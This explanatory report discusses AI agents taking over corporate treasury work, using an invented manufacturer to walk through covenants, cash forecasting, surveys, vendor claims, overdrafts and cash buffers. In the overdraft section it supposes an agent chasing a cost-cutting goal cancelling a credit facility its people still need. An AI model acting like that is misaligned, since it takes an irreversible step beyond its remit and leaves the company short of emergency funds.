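# AI agents in corporate treasury: delegating cash, loans and compliance reporting

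## What a company treasury does and what an agent would take over

A company's treasury manages its cash, borrowing, bank relations and financial risks. Its first duty is to make sure the company can pay its bills on time. Even a profitable company can run short of cash. A manufacturer, for example, may have to pay its staff and suppliers this month but wait until next quarter for its customers to pay. Without cash or credit to cover the gap, it can fail even if it has plenty of orders. The treasury may be one accountant with several other jobs in a small firm, or a department that monitors hundreds of bank accounts in a multinational.

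Much of the work is clerical. According to Singh's *Agentic AI could improve corporate cash forecast accuracy to 90%*, the consultancy EY India estimates that treasury teams spend 60–70% of their time on manual and low-value work, and says a mature team may run 50 to 100 linked spreadsheets. EY sells advice on automating that work, so its estimate is not neutral.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps and carrying them out through tools such as bank connections and email. Banks, software vendors and consultancies now propose giving such agents treasury work, from forecasting cash to dealing with lenders. The work an agent would take over is easiest to see in a company with little room for error.

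### The example company

Brackwell is an invented manufacturer with a parent company and several subsidiaries. It has two facilities, which are agreements under which a lender makes money available on stated terms. One is a £45m term loan, which Brackwell drew in full at the start and must repay by a fixed date. The other is a £40m revolver, which it can draw, repay and draw again until the facility expires; it has drawn £20m. Its main bank also allows it a £5m overdraft, which lets its account go below zero by up to that amount. Overdrafts are usually repayable on demand. The account is currently £3m overdrawn. Another £5m sits idle in the subsidiaries' accounts because it belongs to separate legal entities and nobody has moved it yet.

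The loan agreement contains a covenant, a promise by the borrower, Brackwell, to keep its leverage at or below 3.25. Leverage is net debt divided by EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, adjusted as the agreement specifies.

| Brackwell's starting figures | |
| --- | --- |
| Term loan | £45m |
| Revolver, drawn part (limit £40m) | £20m |
| Overdraft, drawn part (limit £5m) | £3m |
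| Total debt | £68m |
| Less idle cash in subsidiaries' accounts | £5m |
| Net debt | £63m |
| EBITDA, as the agent calculates it | £21m |
| Leverage | 3.0 |
| Covenant maximum | 3.25 |

Headroom is how far a company's figures can worsen before it breaks a covenant, and Brackwell has little. If EBITDA fell from £21m to about £19.4m, a drop of under 8%, leverage would reach the maximum. The agent also calculated the £21m itself. Loan agreements can go into great detail about which one-off costs a borrower may add back to its earnings. If the agent misread those terms and overstated EBITDA by £1.7m, true leverage would be 3.26, in breach of the covenant, while the agent's spreadsheet still showed 3.0.

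Liquidity is cash plus the borrowing a company can draw at short notice. Brackwell has £27m, made up of £5m of cash, £20m undrawn on the revolver and £2m left on the overdraft. Its covenant prevents it from spending most of that. Every pound spent adds a pound to net debt, whether it comes from a subsidiary's account or the revolver, and after £5.25m leverage reaches 3.25, unless the spending raises earnings, which usually takes a while. An agent whose instructions mentioned liquidity but not the covenant would count all £27m as available.

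### An ordinary day

The treasurer starts with the cash position: how much each account holds, what should come in today and what has to go out. Suppose Brackwell's main account opens £3m overdrawn. Wages of £1.4m and supplier invoices of £1.1m are due. Customers should pay in £2.5m, including £2.1m from one customer. If everyone pays, the account will still be £3m overdrawn at the end of the day.

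If the big customer pays tomorrow instead, the account closes £5.1m overdrawn, £0.1m past the limit, and the bank may refuse a payment, possibly the wages. Somebody rings the customer. The treasurer can hold back the supplier payments, which would reduce the overdraft to £4m but annoy some suppliers. She can draw on the revolver, though lenders usually want notice, often a day or more. Or she can bring in some of the idle £5m, if the subsidiaries don't need it this week and the transfer will arrive in time. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to know that this customer always says "tomorrow", or that one supplier will stop deliveries over a late invoice.

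Next, a clerk assembles the day's invoices into a payment file and a manager releases it for payment. Dual approval is the rule that one party prepares a transaction and a different party releases it. It is part of a broader principle, separation of duties, under which no one person controls enough steps to take money and hide the theft. For example, someone who can change a supplier's bank details should not also be able to pay that supplier, and whoever makes the payments should not check the bank statement afterwards. The company also gives its bank a mandate, which states who may act on its accounts and up to what amounts, and the bank should refuse anything outside it.

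Dual approval relies on two people judging each payment separately, so a fraudster who fools the first must also fool the second. If a company gives one agent the login that prepares payments and a second copy of that agent the login that releases them, it formally has dual approval, but both copies may accept the same forged invoice.

The treasurer deals with borrowing most weeks, if not every day. A drawing on the revolver typically runs for a few months, and she then repays it or rolls it over. She also keeps the lenders informed. If she expects Brackwell to break its covenant, she can ask them for a waiver, an agreement not to enforce a term that the borrower has broken or is about to break. Lenders may charge for a waiver, and they are more likely to help a borrower who asks early.

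Reports are due on a schedule. Brackwell typically sends its lenders a compliance certificate each quarter, a signed statement that shows whether it met its covenants. Other reports, such as tax filings, go to public authorities. Preparing them is mostly copying and checking, so it looks like an obvious job for software, but the person who signs the certificate is telling the lenders that the numbers are right.

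### A rule, a recommendation and an action

Treasuries have automated parts of their daily work for decades. The standard example is the nightly sweep, in which the bank moves any positive balance in each subsidiary's account into the parent's main account at a fixed hour. People made the decision once, when they wrote the rule, and the software repeats it. A sweep is completely predictable, but it can still do the wrong thing, such as emptying a subsidiary's account the night before payday because nobody wrote in an exception.

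An assistant built on a language model works differently. It reads the balances and the unpaid invoices and suggests that the treasurer move £2m from one subsidiary today because the big customer looks likely to pay late. She agrees or disagrees, and if she agrees she makes the transfer herself. A bad suggestion costs nothing unless she acts on it. (She may well act on it, of course, if the last two hundred suggestions were good.)

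The same software becomes an agent when the company gives it a goal, a bank connection and an email account. The goal might be to keep the main account within its limit at the lowest cost. The agent writes to the customer, reads the reply, picks a subsidiary, decides on an amount and sends the transfer instruction. It does this without a rule written for this morning's situation, and without anyone checking the transfer first.

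*Agentic Payments* (2026), published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, makes a similar distinction for payments. It defines agentic payments, in the narrow sense, as payment processes that AI agents autonomously plan, initiate and steer towards a goal. How much this changes the payment process depends on the agent's autonomy. With low autonomy, the user gives an explicit order and fixes details such as the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only carries out the technical step. With high autonomy, the agent chooses the means, timing and settlement route, and can trigger payments within a given mandate without a person authorising each one. In the extreme case, a signal from another application is enough to trigger a payment.

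Autonomy covers both who decides and who executes. An assistant works out what to do and leaves a person to do it, while the Bundesbank's low-autonomy agent executes a decision that someone else has made. Brackwell's treasurer might reasonably be comfortable with either. The risk changes when one piece of software does both, because a wrong decision can then reach the bank without going through a person.

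The Bundesbank expects that in practice users will keep agents within preset limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payment methods, and compares this to the mandate a customer signs for a direct debit. "Mandate" here means the user's permission to the agent, which may differ from the bank mandate, the company's instruction to its bank. These limits are generally called authority limits, and a company can set them by amount, counterparty, purpose or time.

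The Bundesbank also notes that a rule-based system is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, whereas an agent built on a language model decides on the basis of probabilities and the context it receives. The agent can adapt where a fixed rule can't, but its decisions are harder to reproduce and trace. If Brackwell's agent faced the late-customer morning twice with identical balances, it might pull £2m from a subsidiary the first time and delay paying suppliers the second. Either decision could be defensible. But a treasurer who saw the first in a trial can't be certain what the agent will do on the day, and an auditor who asks why it chose the second may get a fluent explanation that nobody can check by running the case again.

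A company can approve a cash sweep by reading its rule, but this variability means it cannot approve an agent that way. People are inconsistent too, so variability alone is not a reason to reject agents. The Bundesbank lists other risks, including manipulation, unclear liability and herd behaviour by similar agents.

### How many companies use agents

Very few finance teams appear to use AI agents to manage cash flow. *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026), from PYMNTS, an American outlet that covers payments, puts the share using agentic AI for this at 5%, against 6% in 2025. A one-point drop in a survey means little. Over the same period, the share using generative AI, which produces text or analysis on request, rose from 16% to 80%.

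The 80% figure is somewhat doubtful. Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a financial research firm, surveyed more than 100 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that fewer than 10% of treasury teams used AI for core functions such as financial forecasting and fraud detection, Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February. Half had not started using AI at all. Some teams will have adopted AI between February and October, but surely not enough to explain the difference. The two surveys probably measured different things. PYMNTS asked about finance teams, a wider group than treasuries, and an analyst who pastes a cash report into a chatbot may well count as a user in one survey but not the other.

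Crisil attributes the slow start to a lack of expertise and messy data. Miarka (2026), a Crisil analyst, adds in *AI in corporate treasury* that even the companies that have begun have made only limited progress. According to survey results published by Deutsche Bank, about 40% of corporate treasury departments run on several enterprise resource planning systems with limited integration between them. A company uses this software to record its orders, invoices and accounts. If three of Brackwell's subsidiaries kept their invoices in three systems that did not share data, its agent would be wrong about the cash position before it made any decision.

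The evidence on agents that act conflicts less. The Bundesbank judges that agentic payments have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage. Even the 5% figure may be too high, because companies use the word "agent" loosely. PayPal's treasury, for example, has what PYMNTS calls a conversational AI agent, but staff use it to ask questions about cash positions and risks, which makes it an assistant.

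Other surveys measure interest in AI. OvationCXM (2026) had a panel company survey 522 American finance professionals, and 72% said they would let agents act in their banking workflows if this were secure and compliant, a condition that removes the main reason to refuse. OvationCXM, which sells software for connecting clients' agents to banks, also reports that 69% of respondents would pay their bank for such a connection. TIS (2026), which sells treasury software, supported a study with results less favorable to vendors: 46% of treasurers were evaluating AI, and 47% knew of its use in cash forecasting but had no immediate plans to adopt it. TreasurySpring's *AI in Treasury Report 2026* (2026) likewise found high interest and little everyday use, and reported that treasurers trust AI least with the job they most want to give it.

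### Announcements and systems in use

Trade press coverage can give a different picture. In *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (August 2026), PYMNTS reported that agents were "now performing core treasury functions autonomously", less than two months before it published the 5% figure. The article's first example is an experiment in managing a bank's cash, not a company's, and no money moved. It comes from a working paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. According to SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, Aldasoro and Desai gave an AI agent written descriptions of simplified situations like those a bank's cash manager faces, with a liquidity position and a queue of waiting payments.

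PwC, an accountancy and advisory firm, and OpenAI, which makes the models behind ChatGPT, have announced something closer to a product. *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026) reports that they promise agents that will carry out planning, forecasting, payments, treasury and tax work under the supervision of PwC employees. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's own finance department, which they call "customer zero". OpenAI says its agents there monitor payments, review contracts and update forecasts, and that it processed five times more contracts without adding staff. These claims may be true, but they come from the seller and include no error rate, and neither reviewing a contract nor monitoring a payment involves sending money. PwC would earn fees from installing such systems and has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

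In November, Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026) described agents that forecast a shortfall, weigh the options and then carry out transfers, investments or outside borrowing. Those tasks make up most of Brackwell's day. But the companies released only a white paper setting out a roadmap and safeguards, and both have services to sell if treasurers follow it.

J.P. Morgan, which sells payment and treasury services to companies, has published a story about an imagined morning at a mid-sized manufacturer. Overnight, AI software detects that a supplier has changed its invoicing currency, prices a hedge (a trade that offsets the currency risk) against three quotes and queues it for approval. The treasurer approves it in nine seconds. The finance chief looks at a simulation in which the company breaks a debt covenant within 60 days in 12% of 4,000 scenarios. The AI recommends drawing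 on the company's revolving credit line, but the finance chief does not, because the assumptions behind the recommendation look out of date. People make both decisions, even though the bank wrote the story to promote AI in treasury. J.P. Morgan also describes negotiation between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent, but says this does not exist anywhere yet.

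## Forecasting cash

A cash forecast estimates how much money a company will have over the coming days, weeks or quarters. Brackwell's treasurer uses it to decide whether to draw on the revolver before payday or leave it undrawn and save the interest. EY's *From spreadsheet heroics to autonomous treasury* recommends forecasting as one of the first jobs to give an agent, because an agent that only advises cannot send a payment.

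### Direct and indirect forecasts

A direct forecast lists the receipts and payments the company expects and adds them up by date. It works best from tomorrow to about three months ahead, because most of the invoices and wages that will change the balance by then already exist or are easy to foresee. Beyond that the list is incomplete because, for example, Brackwell hasn't yet made the sales that its customers will pay for next year.

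An indirect forecast takes expected accounting earnings and adjusts for whatever makes cash differ from them. Suppose Brackwell expects EBITDA of £5.25m next quarter, but its customers will end the quarter owing £2m more than they did at the start. That £2m counts as earnings but hasn't arrived as cash. After subtracting it, along with £1.2m for interest, £0.6m for tax and £1m for equipment, cash rises by only £0.45m.

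This method is used for forecasts from a quarter to several years ahead. It can show a covenant problem coming, since leverage depends on EBITDA, but it can't show whether Thursday's wages will clear. Where the two forecasts overlap, they should roughly agree. If the direct forecast has cash falling by £3m over the same quarter, one of them contains a mistake, and averaging them would hide it.

### Building a direct forecast

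The agent starts by collecting bank balances, unpaid customer and supplier invoices, and the dates for payroll, tax, interest and loan repayments. Much of the outgoing cash needs no prediction. Brackwell knows its wages almost to the pound, the loan agreement fixes the interest dates, and the company decides, within limits, when to pay suppliers. Receipts are harder to predict because customers may not pay on the due date.

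Statistical models can predict the actual payment date from the customer's past behaviour. *Financial Management System for SMEs* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes a system for freelancers and small firms that predicts whether a customer will pay an invoice within seven days of its due date. It uses the amount, the payment terms and the customer's record of paying late. The paper measures balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on late and punctual invoices, so guessing scores 0.5. The system scored 0.72 on a public set of 2,466 invoices but only 0.56 on a start-up's 297 invoices, where half the customers had just one or two. Brackwell has years of history with its big customer, but it would face the same lack of data with a new one.

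A language model can help prepare the data for a cash forecast. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a system at Slope, a lender that reads applicants' bank accounts to judge whether they can repay. A language model turns each cryptic bank statement line into a named counterparty, a category and a payment method. A much smaller model then uses this information, the past dates and amounts, and the calendar to predict when that counterparty's next payment will come. Without information about who the counterparty was, the small model correctly predicted 17% fewer of the next payments where there were only three to five past transactions. With a long history, the dates were mostly enough to predict the next payment.

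A statistical model has too little past data to forecast one-off events, such as a legal settlement or the purchase of a machine, because Brackwell may buy such a machine once in ten years. A language model can read in the contract that the last £0.8m is due 30 days after installation, find the email that moves the installation to 10 March, and forecast the payment for 9 April. It should keep links to the clause and the email beside the figure so that a person can quickly check both.

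The forecast should then give the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose Brackwell's big customer has a 70% chance of paying today. If it pays, the main account will close £3m overdrawn. Otherwise the overdraft will reach £5.1m, just past its limit. The weighted average is an overdraft of about £3.6m, which is within the limit but matches neither outcome. A forecast that gave only this average would leave out the 30% chance of a refused payment.

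Wu and Huang's model estimates the probability that a customer will pay on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that the customer won't pay at all. One customer in their data paid on the second Wednesday of every month, so the gap between payments was always four or five weeks. The model's probabilities peaked at 28 and 35 days, whereas a single best estimate could have fallen between them, when this customer never pays.

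With hundreds of invoices, the agent can draw a payment date for each one, add up the payments and repeat this thousands of times. The treasurer can use the low end of the range of totals to decide how much spare cash to hold. Drawing each customer's date independently is a mistake, because many customers pay late at the same time in a recession.

Finally, the agent compares the forecast with the bank statement and sorts the misses by cause. If a customer is paying a week late, next week's receipts will be higher than planned, but if the customer cancelled the order, the money won't come at all. A language model can draft an explanation of each miss from emails and invoices, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. Repeated misses are a reason to change the statistical model, but a single miss usually isn't.

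### How large was the error?

Suppose Brackwell forecast receipts of £20m and payments of £19.5m for last month. Receipts came in at £21m and payments at £19m.

| | Forecast | Actual | Error, as a share of actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipts | £20.0m | £21.0m | about 5% |
| Payments | £19.5m | £19.0m | about 3% |
| Net flow | £0.5m | £2.0m | 75% |

The forecasts of receipts and payments both look good, but the forecast of net flow, the difference between them, was badly wrong. Receipts and payments nearly cancel out, so a small percentage error in each can produce a large percentage error in net flow. This time the main account ended the month with more cash than expected. Had receipts instead fallen £1m short and payments run £0.5m over, it would have been £4m overdrawn rather than the expected £2.5m overdrawn.

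Percentage errors are also misleading when net flow is near zero. If net flow had been £0.1m, a miss of £0.4m would have counted as a 400% error. A treasurer is better off tracking the error in pounds, along with its direction, because a forecast that is always £1m too high needs a different correction from one that is sometimes £1m too high and sometimes £1m too low.

Monthly totals can also hide the lowest balance within the month. If Brackwell had paid out £12m by the 15th and received only £9m, it would have been £6m overdrawn, £1m past its limit, even if the forecast for the whole month had been perfect. For an agent managing an overdraft, the lowest daily balance matters more than the month-end balance.

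A forecast's error should also be compared with that of a simple benchmark. *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the US government's Office of Financial Research, scores forecasting methods against a historical average. A score near zero means the method forecast about as well as that average. If a forecast gives a 90% range, outcomes should fall inside it about nine times in ten, and the range should be narrow enough to be useful.

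### EY's 90%

In a report that Singh covered on 2 September 2026, EY India says 90% forecast accuracy is "achievable with agentic AI on 30/60/90-day liquidity". Singh gives the figure as "up to" 90%. EY also says forecast variance is typically above 20% in spreadsheet-led treasuries. EY doesn't define accuracy or variance or describe any test, and it gives "EY analysis" as the source.

The accuracy of Brackwell's forecast for the month depends on which figure is measured. If accuracy means 100% minus the error, the forecast was 95% accurate on receipts, 97% on payments and 25% on net flow. EY uses the word "liquidity", which could mean cash plus undrawn credit. On that measure Brackwell forecast £27.5m and ended with £29m, which is 95% accurate. But a treasurer who simply assumed that liquidity would stay at £27m would have been 93% accurate, because most of the total is undrawn credit, which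 hardly changes.

It is also odd to give one figure for 30, 60 and 90 days, since forecasts normally get less accurate the further ahead they look. Accuracy depends on the level of detail too. If one subsidiary ends £1m above forecast and another £1m below, the errors cancel out in the group forecast even though the forecasts for both subsidiaries' accounts are wrong.

The claim may still be true on some reasonable measure. A company that hears it from a seller should ask for the error in net flow and in the lowest daily balance, for each account and horizon, using forecasts saved before the outcome was known. It should also ask how its old spreadsheet did over the same months.

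### Tests on company data

The most thorough recent test, *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), concerns the indirect method. The paper tests how well models forecast 78 items in American companies' accounts, up to five years ahead, from three years of history. It compares Forma, the team's own small specialist model, with older statistical methods and three large language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

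The main measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. A score of zero means the forecast is no better than assuming the average change. Forma scored 29.9% and the best language model 18.6%. At five years the gap was wider, at 23.7% against 7.8%. Forma led even though the language models' training data may have included the actual results.

The language models' average absolute error was close to Forma's (0.362 to 0.368 against 0.348, in standardised units). R² squares the errors, so it gives large misses much more weight. Large misses are the dangerous ones for a company as near its covenant limit as Brackwell, so the R² result should count for more.

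None of this rules out using an agent, because newer language models exist and an agent can run a specialist model as a tool instead of extrapolating the figures itself. The specialist model need not be new. A random forest, a method from 2001, slightly beat Forma when forecasting one quarter ahead. Johnson and colleagues also gave Forma the companies' true future revenue to see how much its other forecasts improved. R² for cash-flow items rose by only 0.7 percentage points, so Brackwell could forecast its sales perfectly and still be wrong about its cash.

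Fahad and Jearah (2026) show in *Authentic SEC Data and Regime-Aware Ensemble Learning for Corporate Cash Flow Forecasting* that a model can look more accurate than it is when tested on estimated data. They forecast quarterly operating cash flow at Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The model's average error was 4.5% on quarterly figures they had estimated by spreading annual totals in proportion to sales, but 7.9% on the figures the companies reported, because real cash flow varies more from quarter to quarter. They rightly limit their claims to those five companies, where percentage errors stay small partly because the cash flows are so large, unlike Brackwell's £2m.

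Evidence on direct forecasts is weaker. Małkus and colleagues report cash-flow errors of 9% to 13%, but they tested on 1,000 simulated users, and the simulation probably favors their model because both are built around the same kind of project work. Wu and Huang used about 47 million real bank transactions. Their model predicted payment dates to within a day 93% more often than Slope's existing system did. They withhold the absolute figures as commercially sensitive, so the rise could be from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 87%. They were also testing their employer's product, and for lending decisions rather than treasury.

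Companies report successes too. According to NeuGroup's *Exceeding a Skeptic's Expectations* (2024), machine learning models at the engineering company Bechtel beat its traditional cash forecasts, which surprised the assistant treasurer who ran the project. NeuGroup's *Working Cash Flow Forecast Magic With Data Wizards and ML Models* (2025) describes a very large company that improved its currency cash-flow forecasts after five years of work with its own data scientists. Both accounts come from the teams that did the work. Few companies of Brackwell's size could assign data scientists to a similar project.

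### PayPal and FIS

PayPal's treasury manages about $13.5bn of the company's own cash and $39.5bn of customers' money. In *Inside PayPal's treasury transformation*, Buchholz (2026) reports that the share of cash the team could see automatically rose from 78% to nearly 100% across about 1,000 accounts. The team also retired 90 spreadsheets and saved about 1,700 hours a year.

According to Buchholz, these gains came from making proper use of PayPal's treasury management system, the software that records its cash and trades. PayPal had been using only 10–20% of the system's functions. It built AI on top of the system afterwards, but PYMNTS presents the gains alongside PayPal's AI assistant, which could suggest that the assistant produced them. In July, PayPal was still working on two more agents. One for assessing counterparties was nearly ready, and one for opening and closing bank accounts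 was still at the design stage.

The case is therefore good evidence that a company can see its cash better, but it contains no example of software deciding to move money. Nor does near-complete visibility mean near-perfect forecasting. PayPal reports accuracy above 99% for cash positioning, which concerns where the money stands, not where it will be in 60 days. (Buchholz's article appeared in a Deutsche Bank publication, and PayPal is a Deutsche Bank client.)

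FIS, an American financial technology company, launched a forecasting product in October 2026 as part of its Agentic Insights Suite. The product simulates many possible outcomes and lets users test how late receipts or faster payments would affect liquidity, which is the right design for Brackwell's problem with late-paying customers. FIS's brochure, *Agentic Insights Suite* (2026), promises "autonomy with intelligence" and "unmatched accuracy" but gives no accuracy figure. The launch announcement makes the more modest claim that the suite gathers data, runs the analysis and recommends what to do.

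### How forecasts go wrong

Stale data is probably the most common failure. If a bank connection fails overnight, the agent can end up building today's forecast on yesterday's balance. Warning signs include a busy account whose balance matches the previous day's to the penny, and an opening balance that differs from the last closing one. Every balance should carry the time the bank supplied it, and the agent should refuse to forecast from an old one. Coalition Greenwich found that about one in five large companies still works with spreadsheets and manual processes, where nobody may notice that a balance is old. In treasuryXL's *Plans & Experiences with AI in Cash Forecasting*, every treasurer on the panel said that poor data limited what they could do.

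Double counting often comes from combining sources. For example, the agent may find a £1m invoice in the accounts and an email from the customer promising to pay it, and enter both. It can also happen when Brackwell moves its idle £5m into the main account but the subsidiaries' balances update a day later, so the agent counts £10m for that day. Most of these errors can be caught by checking that expected receipts from a customer don't exceed what it owes plus likely new sales, and that transfers within the group add up to zero. To avoid a related mistake, the system built by Małkus and colleagues uses the larger figure when a month has both planned income and an average from past months, instead of adding the two.

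A change in a customer's payment habits is harder to catch because the old data is correct. If a customer that always paid after 30 days starts paying after 45, the forecast is too high every week until the model adjusts. The change shows up as a run of misses in the same direction from the same customer. Days that pass without a payment are also informative. When Wu and Huang updated each prediction to account for them, the error in their estimated probability that a payment would come at all fell about fivefold. The model also needs examples of customers who stopped paying altogether. Without them, Wu and Huang's model made 31% more predictions, and a smaller share of those were correct.

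The opposite mistake is to assume that a slow payer won't pay at all. An earlier version of Wu and Huang's model looked only 90 days ahead, but three calendar months can last up to 92 days. In all 46 test cases of regular quarterly payments that arrived on schedule, the model rated "no payment" as more likely than payment on any single day.

A reviewer who would have caught a wrong figure on its own may accept it when it comes with a confident explanation. Suppose Brackwell's agent reports that receipts beat the forecast by £1m because sales are growing, when a customer actually paid next month's invoice early. The total is right and the explanation is plausible, but next month's forecast will be too high by at least £1m. A good explanation names the invoices and bank entries that support it, and their amounts add up to the difference. A wrong figure can also lead an agent to abandon correct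 reasoning. In a simulated company in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly worked out that lending was draining the cash, then dropped the point when a forecasting tool with an unrealistic default interest rate showed cash doubling.

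## Moving cash and clearing an overdraft

Brackwell pays 8% interest on its £3m overdraft, while the £5m in its subsidiaries' accounts earns 1%. If it used £3m of that cash to repay the overdraft, it would save £240,000 a year in interest and give up £30,000, a net saving of £210,000 a year, or about £575 a day. An agent could spot this quickly, but it would still have to work out how much cash can move, and from which companies. The instruction "clear the overdraft" is also ambiguous.

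### Repaying an overdraft or cancelling it

Repaying the overdraft brings the account back to zero and leaves the £5m limit in place. If a customer pays late tomorrow, Brackwell can go overdrawn again without asking anyone. Cancelling it ends the bank's agreement to lend, and if Brackwell later wants the overdraft back, the bank can refuse or charge more.

| | Today | After repaying £3m | After repaying and cancelling |
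| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | £5m | £2m | £2m |
| Undrawn overdraft | £2m | £5m | none |
| Undrawn revolver | £20m | £20m | £20m |
| Liquidity | £27m | £27m | £22m |
| Net debt | £63m | £63m | £63m |

Neither act changes net debt, so leverage stays at 3.0 and an agent that monitored only the covenant would see no difference between them. Under the terms in Santander's *Overdraft* (2026), a factsheet for corporate customers, the bank charges a fee at set-up and at each annual renewal, and the customer may cancel at any time. An agent with the goal of cutting borrowing costs could therefore treat cancelling an undrawn overdraft as a saving. Later changes to the limit can also cost money. According to Santander's *Business overdrafts*, a customer who lowers it mid-year gets no refund of the annual fee, and one who raises it pays another.

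The overdraft is not a very dependable reserve, though. NatWest and Allica Bank can both cancel an overdraft and demand repayment at any time, and Bank of Ireland accepts no obligation to continue one after its review date. A bank is most likely to use these rights when Brackwell looks weak, which is when Brackwell would need the money. The Lending Standards Board's *Standards of Lending Practice for business customers* (2024) asks British lenders that change a customer's terms to give the customer reasonable time to find other finance, but it is aimed at smaller firms and probably doesn't cover Brackwell. Because of these risks, it makes sense to hold some cash as well as keeping the overdraft.

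Repaying the overdraft may also help Brackwell keep the facility. Bank of Ireland describes a continuing overdraft as suitable for an account that moves in and out of credit, which doesn't fit an account that sits £3m overdrawn all year. The safe instruction to the agent is "repay the balance and leave the limit unchanged", leaving any decision to end a facility to a person.

### Which cash can move

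The agent first lists every account with its balance, its currency and the company that owns it. Some of the cash in an account may be needed for upcoming payments. If a subsidiary holds £1.2m on Tuesday and owes £0.9m in wages on Thursday, only £0.3m is spare.

Each subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so moving its cash to the parent requires a legal basis. Usually the subsidiary lends the money to the parent, pays it as a dividend or uses it to repay an existing debt. A loan is the easiest to reverse. It should have a written agreement and, typically, an interest rate that unrelated companies might have agreed to, because tax authorities look for profits shifted between companies in a group. If the subsidiary is abroad, the parent may have to withhold tax from the interest. The subsidiary's directors also need good grounds to believe the parent can repay, since a default could leave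 the subsidiary unable to pay its own suppliers.

Dividends are harder to undo than loans, and they must normally come out of accumulated profits. They also go to every shareholder, so if outside investors own 20% of a subsidiary, a £1m dividend sends £200,000 out of the group. A loan avoids that, but minority owners may object to financing the majority owner, and their shareholders' agreement may give them a veto. Some countries restrict transfers abroad, and Brackwell's own loan agreement may limit lending between group companies.

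A language model can read these documents and draft an answer for each account, and a lawyer should check the drafts before the agent is first used. The checked answers can go in a table that shows which company may lend to which, up to what amount and under which agreement. If an account isn't in the table, the agent leaves its cash alone. The example below assumes that all £5m may move.

### How much to leave behind

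The buffer is the cash the company leaves in place in case the forecast is wrong. Suppose the daily error in Brackwell's forecast of group net cash flow has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of £0.8m. If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the shortfall will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred.

One-day buffer = 2.33 × £0.8m = £1.86m

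That leaves £3.14m, so the agent can move £3m, clear the overdraft balance and leave £2m where it is. A 99% buffer still fails on two or three working days a year. With the overdraft facility open, going £0.5m overdrawn for a day costs about £110 in interest. If Brackwell had cancelled the facility, the same shortfall could stop it from paying wages.

Brackwell may also need more than a day to find other money. Some errors cancel out over five days, so if they are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of days.

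Five-day buffer = 2.33 × £0.8m × √5 = about £4.2m

This is more than twice the £2m that remains, so the overdraft has to stay open. With it, Brackwell has £7m available at short notice. The £4.2m covers only the balance at the end of the fifth day, but the account may hit its lowest point on Wednesday and recover by Friday. Covering that low point with 99% confidence takes up to about £4.6m.

The calculation also assumes that cash can move between subsidiaries in time to cover errors. Suppose four subsidiaries each had independent errors with a standard deviation of £0.4m. The group's standard deviation would still be £0.8m, but if each company had to cover its own errors, the four one-day buffers would add up to £3.7m, leaving only £1.3m to move.

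### If the errors aren't normal or independent

Forecast errors often depend on one another. If the correlation between any two days' errors is ρ, the √5 in the formula becomes √(5 + 20ρ).

| Errors over five days | 99% buffer |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | £4.2m |
| Correlation of 0.3 between any two days | £6.2m |
| Same error every day | £9.3m |

Brackwell's £7m would cover the middle case but not the last. Which case applies depends on why the forecast misses. When sales are falling, receipts come in below forecast every day and the errors add up. If a customer pays on Tuesday instead of Monday, Tuesday's surplus offsets Monday's shortfall, and the five-day buffer can be smaller than £4.2m.

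It is also doubtful that daily cash flows follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In *Empirical analysis of daily cash flow time series*, Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2016) studied 54 small and medium-sized Spanish companies over an average of about three years each. They rejected a normal distribution for every company, even after removing the extreme days. One company's largest daily net outflow was 22 times its standard deviation, which would practically never happen under a normal distribution. Their test also rejected independence for 30 of the companies, and none had a stable average and spread over time.

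These results describe cash flows, whereas a buffer depends on forecast errors, and a large tax bill that was expected isn't an error. But for 28 of the companies, neither of two models based on the day of the month and the day of the week was more accurate than a simple historical average. When a forecast is no better than an average, its errors are distributed much like the cash flows themselves.

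Extreme days have little effect on the buffer needed at 99%. With a common fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and the same standard deviation, the one-day buffer rises only from £1.86m to £2.1m. At 99.9%, it rises from £2.5m to £4.7m. A company that can tolerate two or three small overdrafts a year can therefore largely ignore extreme days, but a company with no overdraft facility can't.

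The standard deviation also averages over very different days. If it doubled to £1.6m around the end of the quarter, the one-day buffer would be £3.7m. On the morning when Brackwell's biggest customer has a 30% chance of paying its £2.1m late, the agent might bring the main account up only to zero. If the customer then doesn't pay, the account ends the day £2.1m overdrawn. That is a nuisance if the overdraft is open, but without it, even all £2m left in the subsidiaries would be £0.1m too little. The formula doesn't account for this customer, but an agent that reads the invoices and emails can raise the buffer for the day.

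A treasurer can use the company's own past forecast errors instead of a bell curve, adding them up over each run of five days and picking a bad total, such as the cutoff for the worst 1%. But a year has only about 250 working days, so a 1% figure depends on very few of them. It helps to add hypothetical disasters, such as the biggest customer going bankrupt.

### What can move overnight

If the parent and the subsidiary use the same bank, the bank can usually move the money on its own books, often at any hour. Transfers between banks have to go through a payment system. In Britain the main choices are Faster Payments, which is instant, and CHAPS, which handles large payments.

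Faster Payments runs 24/7, and the receiving bank usually credits the money within seconds, according to Payneteasy, a payments vendor. The banks settle with each other later, on business days, but the customer doesn't have to wait. The maximum is £1m per payment, and *Transaction limits*, from the operator Pay.UK, adds that banks can set their own limits. Brackwell would therefore need at least three payments to move £3m.

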